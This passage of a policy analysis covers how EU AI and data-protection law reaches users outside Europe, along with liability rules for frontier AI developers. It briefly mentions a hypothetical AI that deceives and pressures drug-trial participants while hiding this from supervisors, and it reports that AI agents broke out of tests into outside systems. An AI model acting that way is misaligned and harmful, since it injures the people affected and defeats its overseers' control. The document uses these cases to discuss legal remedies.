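Bradford replies that she has always counted reputation among the reasons for uniform conduct. She says some companies can't risk signaling that they care less about other consumers than about Europeans. Siegmann and Anderljung cite the criticism of Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and they expect AI companies to be especially exposed to such complaints from journalists and their own employees. This is a fair answer to the claim that uniform conduct must be rare. But reputation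 is a less durable reason for it than the cost of training a second model, since a company can drop a safeguard once public attention moves on.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, doubts that AI resembles the internet platforms on which Bradford's theory rests. Platforms hold users through networks that are hard to split by country. AI applications work more like plug-ins that customers can swap and suppliers can easily adapt to a national market. Crum also finds the AI Act too procedural to serve as a world standard. It leaves much of its content to technical standards and codes that others have to write, and it uses different strategies for high-risk uses and general-purpose models.

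He proposes "experimentalist governance", a term from the political scientists Sabel and Zeitlin, as a better description. Governments facing the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch one another's results and copy what works. On this account, the EU both learns from other countries and teaches them, and no single rulebook has to prevail.

Crum's argument about markets is stronger for applications than for the models they are built on. Almada and Radu point out that most AI providers build on components or trained models from a few large companies, because few others can afford the data and computing. A small Brazilian firm that builds a medical chatbot on such a model can't remove a safeguard that the developer trained into it. The market for frontier models also remains concentrated, although Crum cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that smaller, more efficient models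 can compete. His point about procedure is more convincing, because a developer can carry out a procedural duty, such as assessing and reducing risks, differently in different markets. A fixed technical limit would leave it less choice.

Almada and Radu accept that the AI Act will probably have a limited Brussels effect, but worry about the approach to risk it will spread. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on its power over the internal market and adopted the methods of product safety law. Those methods measure risk as expected harm, which works better for injuries caused by a machine than for discrimination or for many small intrusions that add up to a large harm. If companies and governments elsewhere treat compliance with the Act as sufficient, they may neglect these harms. Almada and Radu call this the "Brussels side-effect".

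The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* looks for gaps in the AI Act's coverage of deliberate misuse. It divides misuse into nine types and finds only one, state surveillance and oppression, extensively covered. It classes cyber offence as partly covered because the EU relies on older laws against hacking. A country that copied only the AI Act would not import those laws. In its count, the institute gives little weight to the Act's extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

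A believer in the Brussels effect can accept most of this. An incomplete European safeguard can still help people whose own law requires none, and the Leipzig and Brazilian patients suffer the kind of physical harm that product safety law handles best. The side-effect matters more where European compliance displaces a stricter local rule, or where the harm is to privacy or equal treatment.

### Few copies, and a retreat in Brussels

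Governments have been slow to copy the AI Act. Bologa, writing for the American think tank CEPA, found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, with both bills stuck in their legislatures. Peru had passed two laws that resemble the Act but lacked the means to enforce them. South Korea's law uses the Act's language of risk and transparency, but caps fines at 30 million won (about €21,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer.

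*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* gives a more favourable account. Its 2026 survey of developing regions describes the AI Act's influence as similar to that of the EU's data protection law. Both accounts can be right if the Act mainly influences vocabulary. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models.

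In Bradford's theory, companies can adopt a rule worldwide even if no other government has copied it. That few governments have done so is evidence against the de jure effect, but it doesn't rule out the de facto effect. However, without a Brazilian law, the clinic is protected only as long as the developer finds it convenient.

The EU has also weakened the example it sets for other countries. In late 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to its technology laws. *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation* (MacCarthy and Propp, 2025) contrasts the package with a decade of building up regulation. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* attributes the shift to the need for innovation and a "Washington Pull" towards looser American rules. The European Parliament approved the part on AI on 16 June 2026, and the rules for high-risk AI did not take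 effect that August as planned (Perugini, *Europe's regulatory double bind*).

Almada writes in *Mid-Spring Self-Promotion* (2026), a post in his newsletter AI, Law, and Otter Things, that legislators outside Europe used to cite European law against companies that called regulation impossible. They argued that companies able to comply in Europe could comply in other countries too. Opponents of regulation can now answer that Europe tried strict rules and regretted it, even though most of those rules never took effect. Almada also notes that countries have other templates to choose from, some stricter, which makes the European one less appealing.

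The amendments changed the law less than this suggests. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), whose author thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only bought time. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026, and the package added a prohibition. Frontier developers' legal obligations are largely intact. But the amendments damaged expectations, because a company that thinks the EU may retreat again has less reason to build European requirements into its models.

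### What would settle the dispute

The two views differ most on safeguards that a developer can turn on or off by country. Researchers could test this by sending the same dangerous requests from accounts in Germany, Brazil and India and comparing how often the model refuses. Equal refusal rates would support Bradford, but only if European rules require the safeguard and Californian law does not. A higher rate in Germany would support the sceptics, and the gap would directly measure the protection that users in Brazil and India do not get.

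Frankenreiter's question about motives calls for comparing famous chatbots with the less visible services that developers sell to other businesses. If companies keep safeguards consistent to protect their reputation, the safeguards should match across countries in the chatbots, which journalists test, and differ in the business services. If they do so to avoid the cost of a second version, safeguards trained into the model should match across countries in both.

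Whether the EU still has the will to enforce strict rules should become clearer when the AI Office first confronts a large developer, and again in December 2027, when the first postponed high-risk duties are due. If the AI Office ordered a developer to restrict a model and the developer obeyed, that would be good evidence that Bradford's second and third conditions hold. Another postponement would be evidence against the third.

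Almada and Radu's fear would come true if governments outside Europe began to accept European compliance as sufficient and dropped their own stricter requirements. Brazil's bill is the case to watch for whether other countries copy European rules. If the final law obliges developers to evaluate their models before selling them there, Brazil will have its own power over the companies, and the clinic will no longer depend on how much it costs to switch off a filter.

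## The case for liability and the objections to it

Market access conditions work well only if regulators know which safeguards to ask for. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, doubts that they do. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that lawsuits making developers pay for the harm they cause should be the main control on frontier AI, with regulation filling the gaps.

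### Putting a price on the risk

Weil starts from the harm that AI developers cause to others but don't bear themselves. A government can make them bear it through a tax or through liability. A tax suits carbon dioxide because every tonne adds about the same amount to global warming, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. Liability suits AI better. Nobody can say in advance how much risk one decision by a developer adds, so a government could hardly set the tax, but when a model injures someone, an investigator has a fair chance of tracing the injury to one system and the company behind it.

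Weil prefers strict liability to negligence, the American name for the ordinary fault rule. In a negligence case the court asks whether the developer took reasonable care, which in practice means following established methods. A developer that already follows them gains nothing in court by inventing better ones, even though nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Under strict liability the developer pays whether or not it took reasonable care, so it gains from any new safeguard that costs less than the claims it prevents. Judges also don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

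Critics answer that strict liability would discourage too much useful work, because developers create benefits they aren't paid for. Weil replies that governments can reward those benefits directly, with grants and prizes. Excusing developers from paying for harm is a poorly targeted subsidy, since it is worth most to the company with the most dangerous model.

Some disasters would be too large for any developer to pay for, which is called the judgment-proof problem. Weil would make developers pay for the risk of such disasters earlier, when the same kind of failure causes a smaller accident. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe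 costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. It therefore adds $2 billion in punitive damages (payments beyond the victims' own losses), or $20 million per participant.

The damages match the risk only if every release that carries such a risk leads to a smaller accident and a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference, and many developers could not pay that. Weil accepts that his remedy fails if small accidents rarely come before large ones. American law is another obstacle, because courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and resist awards that are a high multiple of the loss. The multiple in this example is 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

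He also wants legislators to require insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could release a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or its investors to set aside enough capital. The developer would start paying for the risk at release, and a cautious company with its own money at stake would have examined the model first.

### Which steps survive a border

Weil wrote mainly about American law, but the externality he starts from is larger when the victim lives abroad. Tracing the harm is then slower but still possible. The patient in Leipzig would need the developer's records, which are in California, and an American statute allows her to ask a federal court there to order the company to produce them for a German lawsuit. Strict liability can also work across borders, since Germany can adopt it for injuries on its own territory without anyone's consent.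 But it makes the developer pay for the risk only to the extent that she can collect damages.

Punitive damages are hard to use across borders. German civil law compensates victims and does not punish, and in 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment. A German court would award the hundred participants in Weil's example their $10 million, but nothing for the catastrophe that did not happen. An American court might do more, but the US Supreme Court held in 2007 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Foreigners who might have died in a catastrophe would be outside the case. Foreign liability therefore has no working equivalent of Weil's remedy for the largest risks.

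Compulsory insurance is the liability measure that a foreign government could most easily use. It could require proof of insurance as a condition of sale, as European countries do for cars that drive in from abroad. An insurer with assets in Germany would give a patient harmed there a solvent company to claim against at home, so she would not have to pursue the developer in California. Insurers' limited capacity would still leave a trillion-dollar disaster uncovered. The EU does not require AI developers to carry insurance.

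### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The European law closest to Weil's proposal is the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), written for small Austrian firms, explains that the new directive covers software whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

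The manufacturer owes compensation if a defect in its product caused the damage, however careful it was. A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Judges have to consider foreseeable use and, if a system keeps learning, the effect of what it learns. Criminal use of a general-purpose model is foreseeable, so the Leipzig patient could argue that people are entitled to expect a filter against malicious code. The hacker's part in the attack would not reduce the developer's liability, because the directive does not allow reductions for the acts of a third party. The developer could not rely on its terms of service or on a statutory cap either. The directive forbids caps like the one in Germany's old law, which limited a manufacturer's total liability for personal injuries from one defect to €85 million.

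Only human beings can claim, and only for losses on a fixed list.

| Loss | Claim under the directive |
|---|---|
| The patient's care and lost earnings | Yes |
| Her pain and suffering | As far as national law allows |
| The clinic's lost income | No, because a company cannot claim |
| The clinic's locked records | No, for the same reason, and because the list leaves out data in professional use |
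| Savings she loses to fraud after the hackers sell her bank details | No, because this is purely financial loss |

The gap for financial loss matters more as AI agents begin to handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive would make the seller of such an agent pay for an injury, but not for lost money. The directive's list also omits discrimination and breaches of privacy, although victims may have claims under other laws.

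### Whom a victim can sue, and what she must prove

When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the victim can claim against the company that stores and ships the product. Distributors and online marketplaces can also become liable if they fail to name a responsible company within a month. Most of these rules suit physical goods better than AI models, because a developer that sells its model over the internet needs no importer or warehouse. The authorised representative is a more promising defendant, because the directive defines the term broadly enough that the representative a foreign developer appoints under the AI Act may be liable for defects. If courts agree, the victim will have a defendant in the EU, though perhaps one with few assets.

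A developer whose model is a component of someone else's product can be liable alongside that product's manufacturer. If a European company builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's model and a flaw in the model injures a patient, the patient can claim full compensation from either the company or the developer.

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the European Union's rules now make this easier. Once the victim's claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If the AI Office found that a developer had neglected its duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, for example, victims could try to use that finding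 in court, provided judges treat the AI Act's duties as product safety rules. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer may rebut all these presumptions.

A developer's most useful defence may be that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. This makes the liability less strict than Weil wants, since frontier models do things that surprise everyone. But the defence covers only defects that could not have been discovered, so a developer that knows users can talk its model out of its refusals cannot rely on it just because nobody knows how to stop them. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), which the law firm Covington updated in August 2026, reports that most governments,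 including Germany's, are keeping the defence, while Finland continues to exclude it.

### Late laws and a small effect

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's count, found that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, while Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December.

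The delay can hurt victims, because a Spanish patient cannot rely on a directive against a private company until Spain has turned it into national law. Spanish judges must read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and if that fails, she can sue the Spanish government for being late. The directive also covers only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so models on sale by then stay under the old rules. Developers replace their models within months, so this second gap should close quickly.

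The directive's easier proof and extra defendants mainly raise victims' chance of winning and collecting, which was one in five for Europeans in the ten-billion-dollar example. If that chance doubled while business and financial losses stayed outside the law, φ would rise from 0.16 to 0.18. The developer would spend about $12 million more on safety, and expected harm would fall from $625 million to $556 million, or 11%. Doubling is an optimistic guess, because easier proof doesn't help a victim who wins and then can't collect.

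### The AI Liability Directive and the fight to revive it

The clinic can't use the Product Liability Directive, so it has to rely on ordinary fault rules, which differ across the 27 member states. The EU once planned to help such claimants. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the file, members asked in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. The Commission proposed something milder on 28 September 2022. Victims would still have had to show fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault led to the damage and ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Companies as well as individuals could have used these rules, for any loss that national law recognised.

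Parliament then set the file aside until it had finished the AI Act. A study for its legal affairs committee recommended in September 2024 that the directive also cover general-purpose models. But in early 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering it through Parliament, called the decision a "strategic mistake" that would leave companies with 27 different national systems, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. That May the internal market committee voted 32 to 15 to reject the text, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

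The dispute returned in 2026 after AI agents broke out of tests and into outside companies' systems. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over the issue in a debate on 22 October. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called withdrawing the directive a big mistake and asked for it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants an act that also covers testing and development. She said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and asked why AI companies should be different. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has floated a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

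Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped lead Parliament's work on the amendments to the AI Act, answered that Europe already has a full set of rules in that Act. She argued that Europe has to lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the world's rules, and that its developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has likewise said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

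These answers do not address the other side's main point. Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's negotiators, observes that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Van Sparrentak's point about testing is also sound. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so the directive probably doesn't cover a model that breaks out of a test in California. Kokalari's worry about competitiveness has less force against liability for frontier models, because most of the companies that would pay are American.

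The revival is still unlikely to succeed. Soares reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but national governments had been very reluctant. Parliament can ask for a new proposal, but only the Commission can make one, and the governments would have to agree to it. The old text would also add less to φ than its supporters suggest, because it would have helped the clinic prove its case but still left it to collect from a company in San Francisco.

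### Whether liability discourages developers from looking

Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School objects in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that liability of any kind discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. Society depends on developers to find those risks. He still defends negligence as the basis of AI liability, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that developers create for others.

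Suppose a developer sees a one in ten chance that its model has a flaw that would cost European victims $50 million. A fix would cost $8 million, and only an internal test would show whether the model needs it. Victims without a test report win and collect 10% of the time, so a developer that doesn't test expects to pay $500,000. If it tests and finds the flaw, the report would help victims win if the flaw were left in place, so the developer will have to buy the fix. Testing therefore has an expected cost of $800,000, plus the price of the test. The developer saves money by not testing, although testing would prevent $5 million of expected harm.

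In this example, ignoring the price of the test, the problem disappears once victims can win more than 16% of the time without the developer's report. Ramakrishnan's objection is therefore strongest where victims are least likely to win without that report, which is usually abroad. Weak foreign liability may discourage testing more than it encourages safety.

Strict liability gives developers a little less reason to avoid testing, since not knowing about a defect doesn't excuse them. The Product Liability Directive's penalty for hiding evidence helps less than it seems to, because a developer that never ran a test has no results to hide. The directive's defence for undiscoverable defects depends on what science could have found, so a developer can't rely on having chosen not to look. But developers produce much of the knowledge about frontier models, and if none of them looks, the defence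 becomes easier for all of them to prove.

A duty to test means developers can't choose whether to do it. The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and Ramakrishnan concludes that governments or neutral experts should check how developers investigate and reduce risks. Weil leaves room for some such rules, but he expects developers facing liability to look for new safety measures without being told to. On these numbers, his expectation is reasonable for a developer that expects to pay for most of the harm, but doubtful for one that expects to pay for a sixth of it.

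### Uncertain law

Weil is responding to an earlier article by Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, who thought tort law might change too slowly to keep up with AI. Weil agrees that judges may be too slow, and wants legislators to settle the rules in advance.

The EU has now legislated, but much remains unsettled, including whether a chatbot's bad advice makes it a defective product. A reader of an Austrian newspaper was hurt after following its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when the author meant minutes. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Developers may argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is information of the same kind. Victims will answer that the chatbot is software, and that the defect lies in how it works.

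National laws add to the uncertainty. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for victims to use the presumptions for complex cases, and Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this. A developer that cannot predict the outcome may still take more care, because it could end up paying too much as well as too little. Uncertainty hurts victims most, because they have to pay lawyers before they know whether they have a case.

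### Compensation funds on the nuclear model

Weil admits that liability alone does not solve the international problem. He suggests a treaty under which countries, above all the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that it is feasible. Tran, who surveyed cross-border harm, looks for models in fields such as vaccine injuries and nuclear power.

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear power around 1960, because an accident could cross borders and ruin any operator. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable and require it to carry insurance. Victims normally sue in the country where the accident happened, and the other members enforce the judgment. In return, most operators' liability is capped. A later treaty, in force since 2015 and whose members include the United States,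 adds a fund that member governments pay into after a serious accident, mainly in proportion to their nuclear capacity. Half of the money is for victims outside the country where the accident happened.

Guaranteed enforcement would be the most valuable part for the patient in Leipzig, but the rest is harder to copy. A nuclear accident has an obvious location, but an attack that a criminal in Germany carries out with a model running on computers in Iowa does not. If the treaty chose the developer's home courts, the patient would have to sue in California. The ceiling on liability is also a problem. Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 American law that limits nuclear operators' liability, as a model for AI because a legal limit would weaken deterrence just as a lack of assets does. A treaty also binds only the countries that join. The Soviet Union belonged to neither convention in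 1986 and paid its neighbours nothing for Chernobyl, and an AI treaty without the United States and China would miss almost every frontier developer.

Whether the fund makes anyone safer depends on how it raises its money. If each developer pays a fixed contribution, a careless one pays no more than a careful one. Such a fund could cover every victim's unpaid losses in the ten-billion-dollar example and still leave expected harm at $625 million. If the fund reclaimed the money from the developer responsible, φ would rise towards 1, and expected harm would fall towards $100 million.

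## Evidence from data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, took effect on 25 May 2018. Researchers have tested the Brussels effect on it more thoroughly than on most other laws. A company needs a legal ground, such as the user's consent, before it collects personal data, and users can ask it to show them their data, correct it or delete it. Before 2018 the maximum fine was between €12,000 and €600,000, depending on the country. It is now €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

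The law covers companies established in the EU, wherever their users live, and foreign companies that target people in the EU. It does not apply when the company and the user are both outside the EU. If an American website still treats a Brazilian visitor as it must treat a German one, that is the de facto Brussels effect. One way to measure it is to divide the improvement for people the law does not cover by the improvement for Europeans. If websites drop ten trackers for Germans and three for Brazilians, the spillover is 30%.

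### Fewer trackers, but mostly for Europeans

Most websites load material from other companies' servers, such as advertisements, videos or tools that count visitors. Each request reveals something about the visitor, such as an internet address. Many of these servers also place a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the browser later. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, counted the outside domains that 110,706 websites contacted between May 2017 and November 2018, which averaged about 16 per site. They grouped the sites by where the owner and the audience were, and estimated how much the count fell when the GDPR took effect, allowing for existing trends.

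| Website owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last group makes up 62% of the sites. These sites had no legal duty to change, yet their cuts on both measures were about 30% as large as those of European sites with European audiences.

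The cuts outside the law's reach did not last. By November 2018 the sites in the last group contacted more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their use of cookies had also returned to its earlier level by October, whereas in the three groups that the law covers the number stayed down. (Cookie use then fell in all four groups. Peukert and colleagues suspect that new versions of the Safari and Firefox browsers, which blocked some tracking, had something to do with it.)

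Even the temporary 30% reduction may overstate the Brussels effect. It was unclear in 2018 exactly when a foreign website counted as targeting Europeans, so some owners may have cut trackers in case the law applied to them. Most of the reduction also came from less popular sites. Among the thousand most visited sites in the world, Peukert and colleagues found no clear reduction where both owner and audience were outside the EU. Frontier developers have more in common with the owners of those sites than with the owners of small ones.

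Peukert and colleagues had one count per site for each date, so they could not see whether a site gave German and Brazilian visitors different pages. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) tested this directly. In January 2025 they loaded the same 525 popular websites from servers in ten countries and recorded connections to known advertising, analytics and social media trackers. The 420 sites that loaded everywhere made an average of 4.8 tracker connections when visited from Germany and Spain, 50.5% fewer than the 9.7 they made when visited from the eight countries outside the EU. The average was lowest in Germany, at 4.2, and highest in California, at 11.7. Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects people inside Europe and does little for anyone else.

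The gap alone does not rule out a spillover, because nobody knows how many trackers these sites would use without the GDPR. If they would use 9.7, people outside Europe have gained nothing. A spillover of 30% would require about 11.8, slightly more than Californians meet today. That many is possible, since California's own privacy law lets websites track visitors until they object.

The crawler also never clicked on anything, and ignoring a cookie banner counts as refusing in Germany but as accepting in California. On a sample of 36 sites, Yu and colleagues found that a German visitor who ignored the banner encountered 48.5% fewer tracker connections than one who accepted. If those sites are typical, a German who clicks "accept" encounters about eight connections per site instead of four. So Europeans who ignore or refuse the banners get far more protection than those who accept.

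The banners spread further than the protection did. About 310 of the 420 sites showed one to German visitors, and 119 of those (38%) showed one in all ten countries. Another 68 sites showed a banner only in Germany and Spain. The 38% probably overstates the spillover, because most of the ten countries have their own notice requirements. A banner is also easy to show and, outside the EU, often changes little about the tracking behind it.

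### One policy for everyone, or two

Tracker counts show what a website does when someone visits, but a crawler cannot observe some of the rights promised in the site's privacy policy, such as the right to have data deleted. Two studies of privacy policies seem to contradict each other.

Frankenreiter collected weekly copies of the policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were American and 336 were European, which he used mainly for comparison. He and a co-author read a random sample of 150 American policies and checked each against nine GDPR requirements, once for European users and once for American users. In October 2018, 52 of the 150 policies met more than half of the requirements for Europeans, but only 10 did so for Americans, a spillover of 19% by this measure.

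Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, compared the policies that companies showed to American and European visitors and found that 75% of the companies used the same policy for both. They studied 177 companies, according to *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with them both. They read the result as evidence that European law protects Americans too.

The two findings are closer than they look. Frankenreiter found that 58 of 150 American policies favoured Europeans, so the other 92, or 61%, treated both groups alike. But at least 82 of those 92 met at most four of the nine requirements for anyone. His conclusion that most services favour Europeans applies to those that strengthened their policies in 2018, whereas Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's 75% includes every firm with a single policy, however weak. Davis says in the interview that many American policies still fall short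 of the GDPR, and that compliance is imperfect even in Europe.

Companies often write a single policy even without foreign pressure. *Contracting for Personal Data*, an earlier study by Davis and Marotta-Wurgler, found that cloud computing firms' policies give ordinary consumers the same terms as more sophisticated customers.

A single document can also give two groups different rights. In 2018 Pinterest showed everyone the same new policy, but its list of rights, such as having data corrected or deleted, began with the words "If you're an EEA user" (the European Economic Area is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Amazon and WhatsApp kept separate documents and updated only the European ones. Of the 67 services in Frankenreiter's data with both an American and a European policy, 33 added clearly more new text to the European one. This sample is biased towards finding differences,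 because a service with a separate European site has already done much of the work of treating Europeans separately.

Some companies that extended European rights to everyone later stopped doing so. Airbnb's policy of April 2018 let any user ask it to erase their personal information. In January 2019 Airbnb changed the policy to say that users could do so "in certain jurisdictions", and no law outside Europe prevented the change.

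### How Facebook moved its users out of the law's reach

In April 2018 Facebook announced new privacy protections for users everywhere, which advocates of the Brussels effect often cite as evidence. But Facebook also changed its terms of service, showing how a company can offer European settings worldwide while limiting its exposure to European law.

Until then, users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with Facebook's Irish subsidiary. Since the GDPR covers companies established in the EU, it would have covered the subsidiary's handling of data about a user in Nairobi or Jakarta. Before the law took effect, Facebook made its American company the provider for most of these users, about 1.5 billion people, including those in Africa, Asia and Australia. This moved them from the second row of the table above to the fourth. Facebook could still give them the European settings,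 but if it withdrew those settings, a user in Nairobi could no longer rely on the GDPR or complain to the Irish regulator. Frankenreiter notes that some commentators think Facebook made the change mainly to escape European enforcement.

Facebook did not treat everyone alike in practice either. It had said it would use facial recognition only for people who turned the feature on. This was true for European users, but for many Americans the feature was on by default. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) included this in a case that Facebook settled for $5 billion in 2019. American law punishes companies that break their own published privacy policies, so a voluntary promise to all users can become enforceable in the United States. A frontier developer that publishes a worldwide safety commitment takes on a similar risk, although the FTC exists mainly to protect American consumers.

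The settlement gave nothing directly to the users whom Facebook had moved. In 2018 those users lost a legal claim, and that loss would not show up in a tracker count or a comparison of privacy settings. The claim matters more than the settings for judging how much harm a developer bears, because φ, the share of harm that the developer expects to pay for, includes only what victims can recover.

### Separation costs, enforcement and reputation

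In Bradford's theory, companies apply a strict rule everywhere when it is hard or expensive to divide their products between markets. Frankenreiter tested this on 70 American websites that had strengthened their privacy policies in 2018. If sites kept uniform policies because separate ones cost too much, those with a larger share of European visitors should have been more likely to give everyone the same rights, since they would save less by treating other visitors differently. Large sites should have been less likely to do so, because they can spread the fixed cost of a second system over more users.

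The data supported neither prediction. The share of European visitors made no clear difference, and larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike. His model gives an online shop with 22 million visits a month a 24% chance of a uniform policy, and one with 113 million a 40% chance. A dating or adult site with 22 million visits has an 81% chance. These sites don't face unusually high separation costs, but their customers have obvious reasons to care about privacy. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample has only 70 sites, but the pattern suggests that companies extend rights when they expect customers to value them or when they fear public criticism. In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago website, Frankenreiter points out that Facebook made its announcement during the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of its users' data.

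Websites can also buy software that separates visitors by location. OneTrust sells software that handles consent notices, and 990 of 4,200 page loads in the crawl by Yu and colleagues contacted its location service. Such a service lets a site show different notices to visitors in Germany and India without building its own system.

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis nevertheless conclude that their results fit a cost explanation, since firms were more likely to extend a GDPR term to Americans when it was cheap to comply with. The two studies are compatible because a company compares the cost of extending a right with the cost of withholding it. On the web, withholding almost any right is cheap, so a right tends to spread only if extending it is cheap too. Telling users that they can complain costs little, while giving up advertising trackers costs money on every visit. This would explain why single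 policies and banners are common outside Europe but low tracking is not.

Enforcement explains the differences in tracking between countries better than the wording of their laws. Seven of the ten countries in the crawl require consent before tracking. Germany and Spain, the only two of these with heavy enforcement, had the least tracking on popular sites, while Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea were all in the middle. Brazil modelled its law closely on the GDPR, but its regulator has mostly pursued data breaches. South Korea has a consent rule like Europe's, but 76% of its popular sites connected to at least one tracker and under 2% showed a cookie banner. By March 2026 European regulators had issued 833 fines, totalling €3.0 billion, for processing data without a sufficient legal basis, though companies have not paid all of them.

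Enforcement matters most when the rule itself is strict. Yu and colleagues rate enforcement in California and Australia above Brazil's, yet both had more tracking than Brazil because their rules allow it until the user objects. The ten countries also provide less evidence on enforcement than their number suggests, because Germany and Spain share the same EU law and amount to little more than one case.

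Fear of European regulators is a weaker explanation for why companies protect people whom the law does not cover. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found no support for the idea that firms put GDPR terms in their American policies in case those policies applied to a European. The strongest predictor of using the terms there was a physical presence in the EU. The two suggest that European staff and lawyers persuade their American colleagues to take the law seriously. A European office also brings more of a company's activity under the GDPR, so some protection that looks voluntary may be legally required.

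Bradford's differentiation cost, the cost to a company of applying different standards in different markets, therefore explains the pattern on the web poorly. Enforcement accounts for most of the protection Europeans get. Which protections people elsewhere get depends on how cheap each right is to extend and whether customers will notice it.

### How much of the effect reaches people outside Europe

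The studies give several estimates of the spillover, and they measure different things.

| Measure | Date | Spillover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside domains and cookies (Peukert and colleagues) | Just after May 2018 | About 30% | Some sites may have thought that the law applied to them |
| The same sites (Peukert and colleagues) | Autumn 2018 | About zero | Short period, no control group |
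| Policies that met most GDPR requirements (Frankenreiter) | October 2018 | 19% | Promises only |
| Cookie banners in all ten countries (Yu and colleagues) | January 2025 | 38% | Other countries also require notices |
| Tracker connections (Yu and colleagues) | January 2025 | Zero to about 30% | Depends on a guess about tracking without the GDPR |
| Same policy for both groups (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis) | Published in 2024 | At most 75% | Counts weak policies too |

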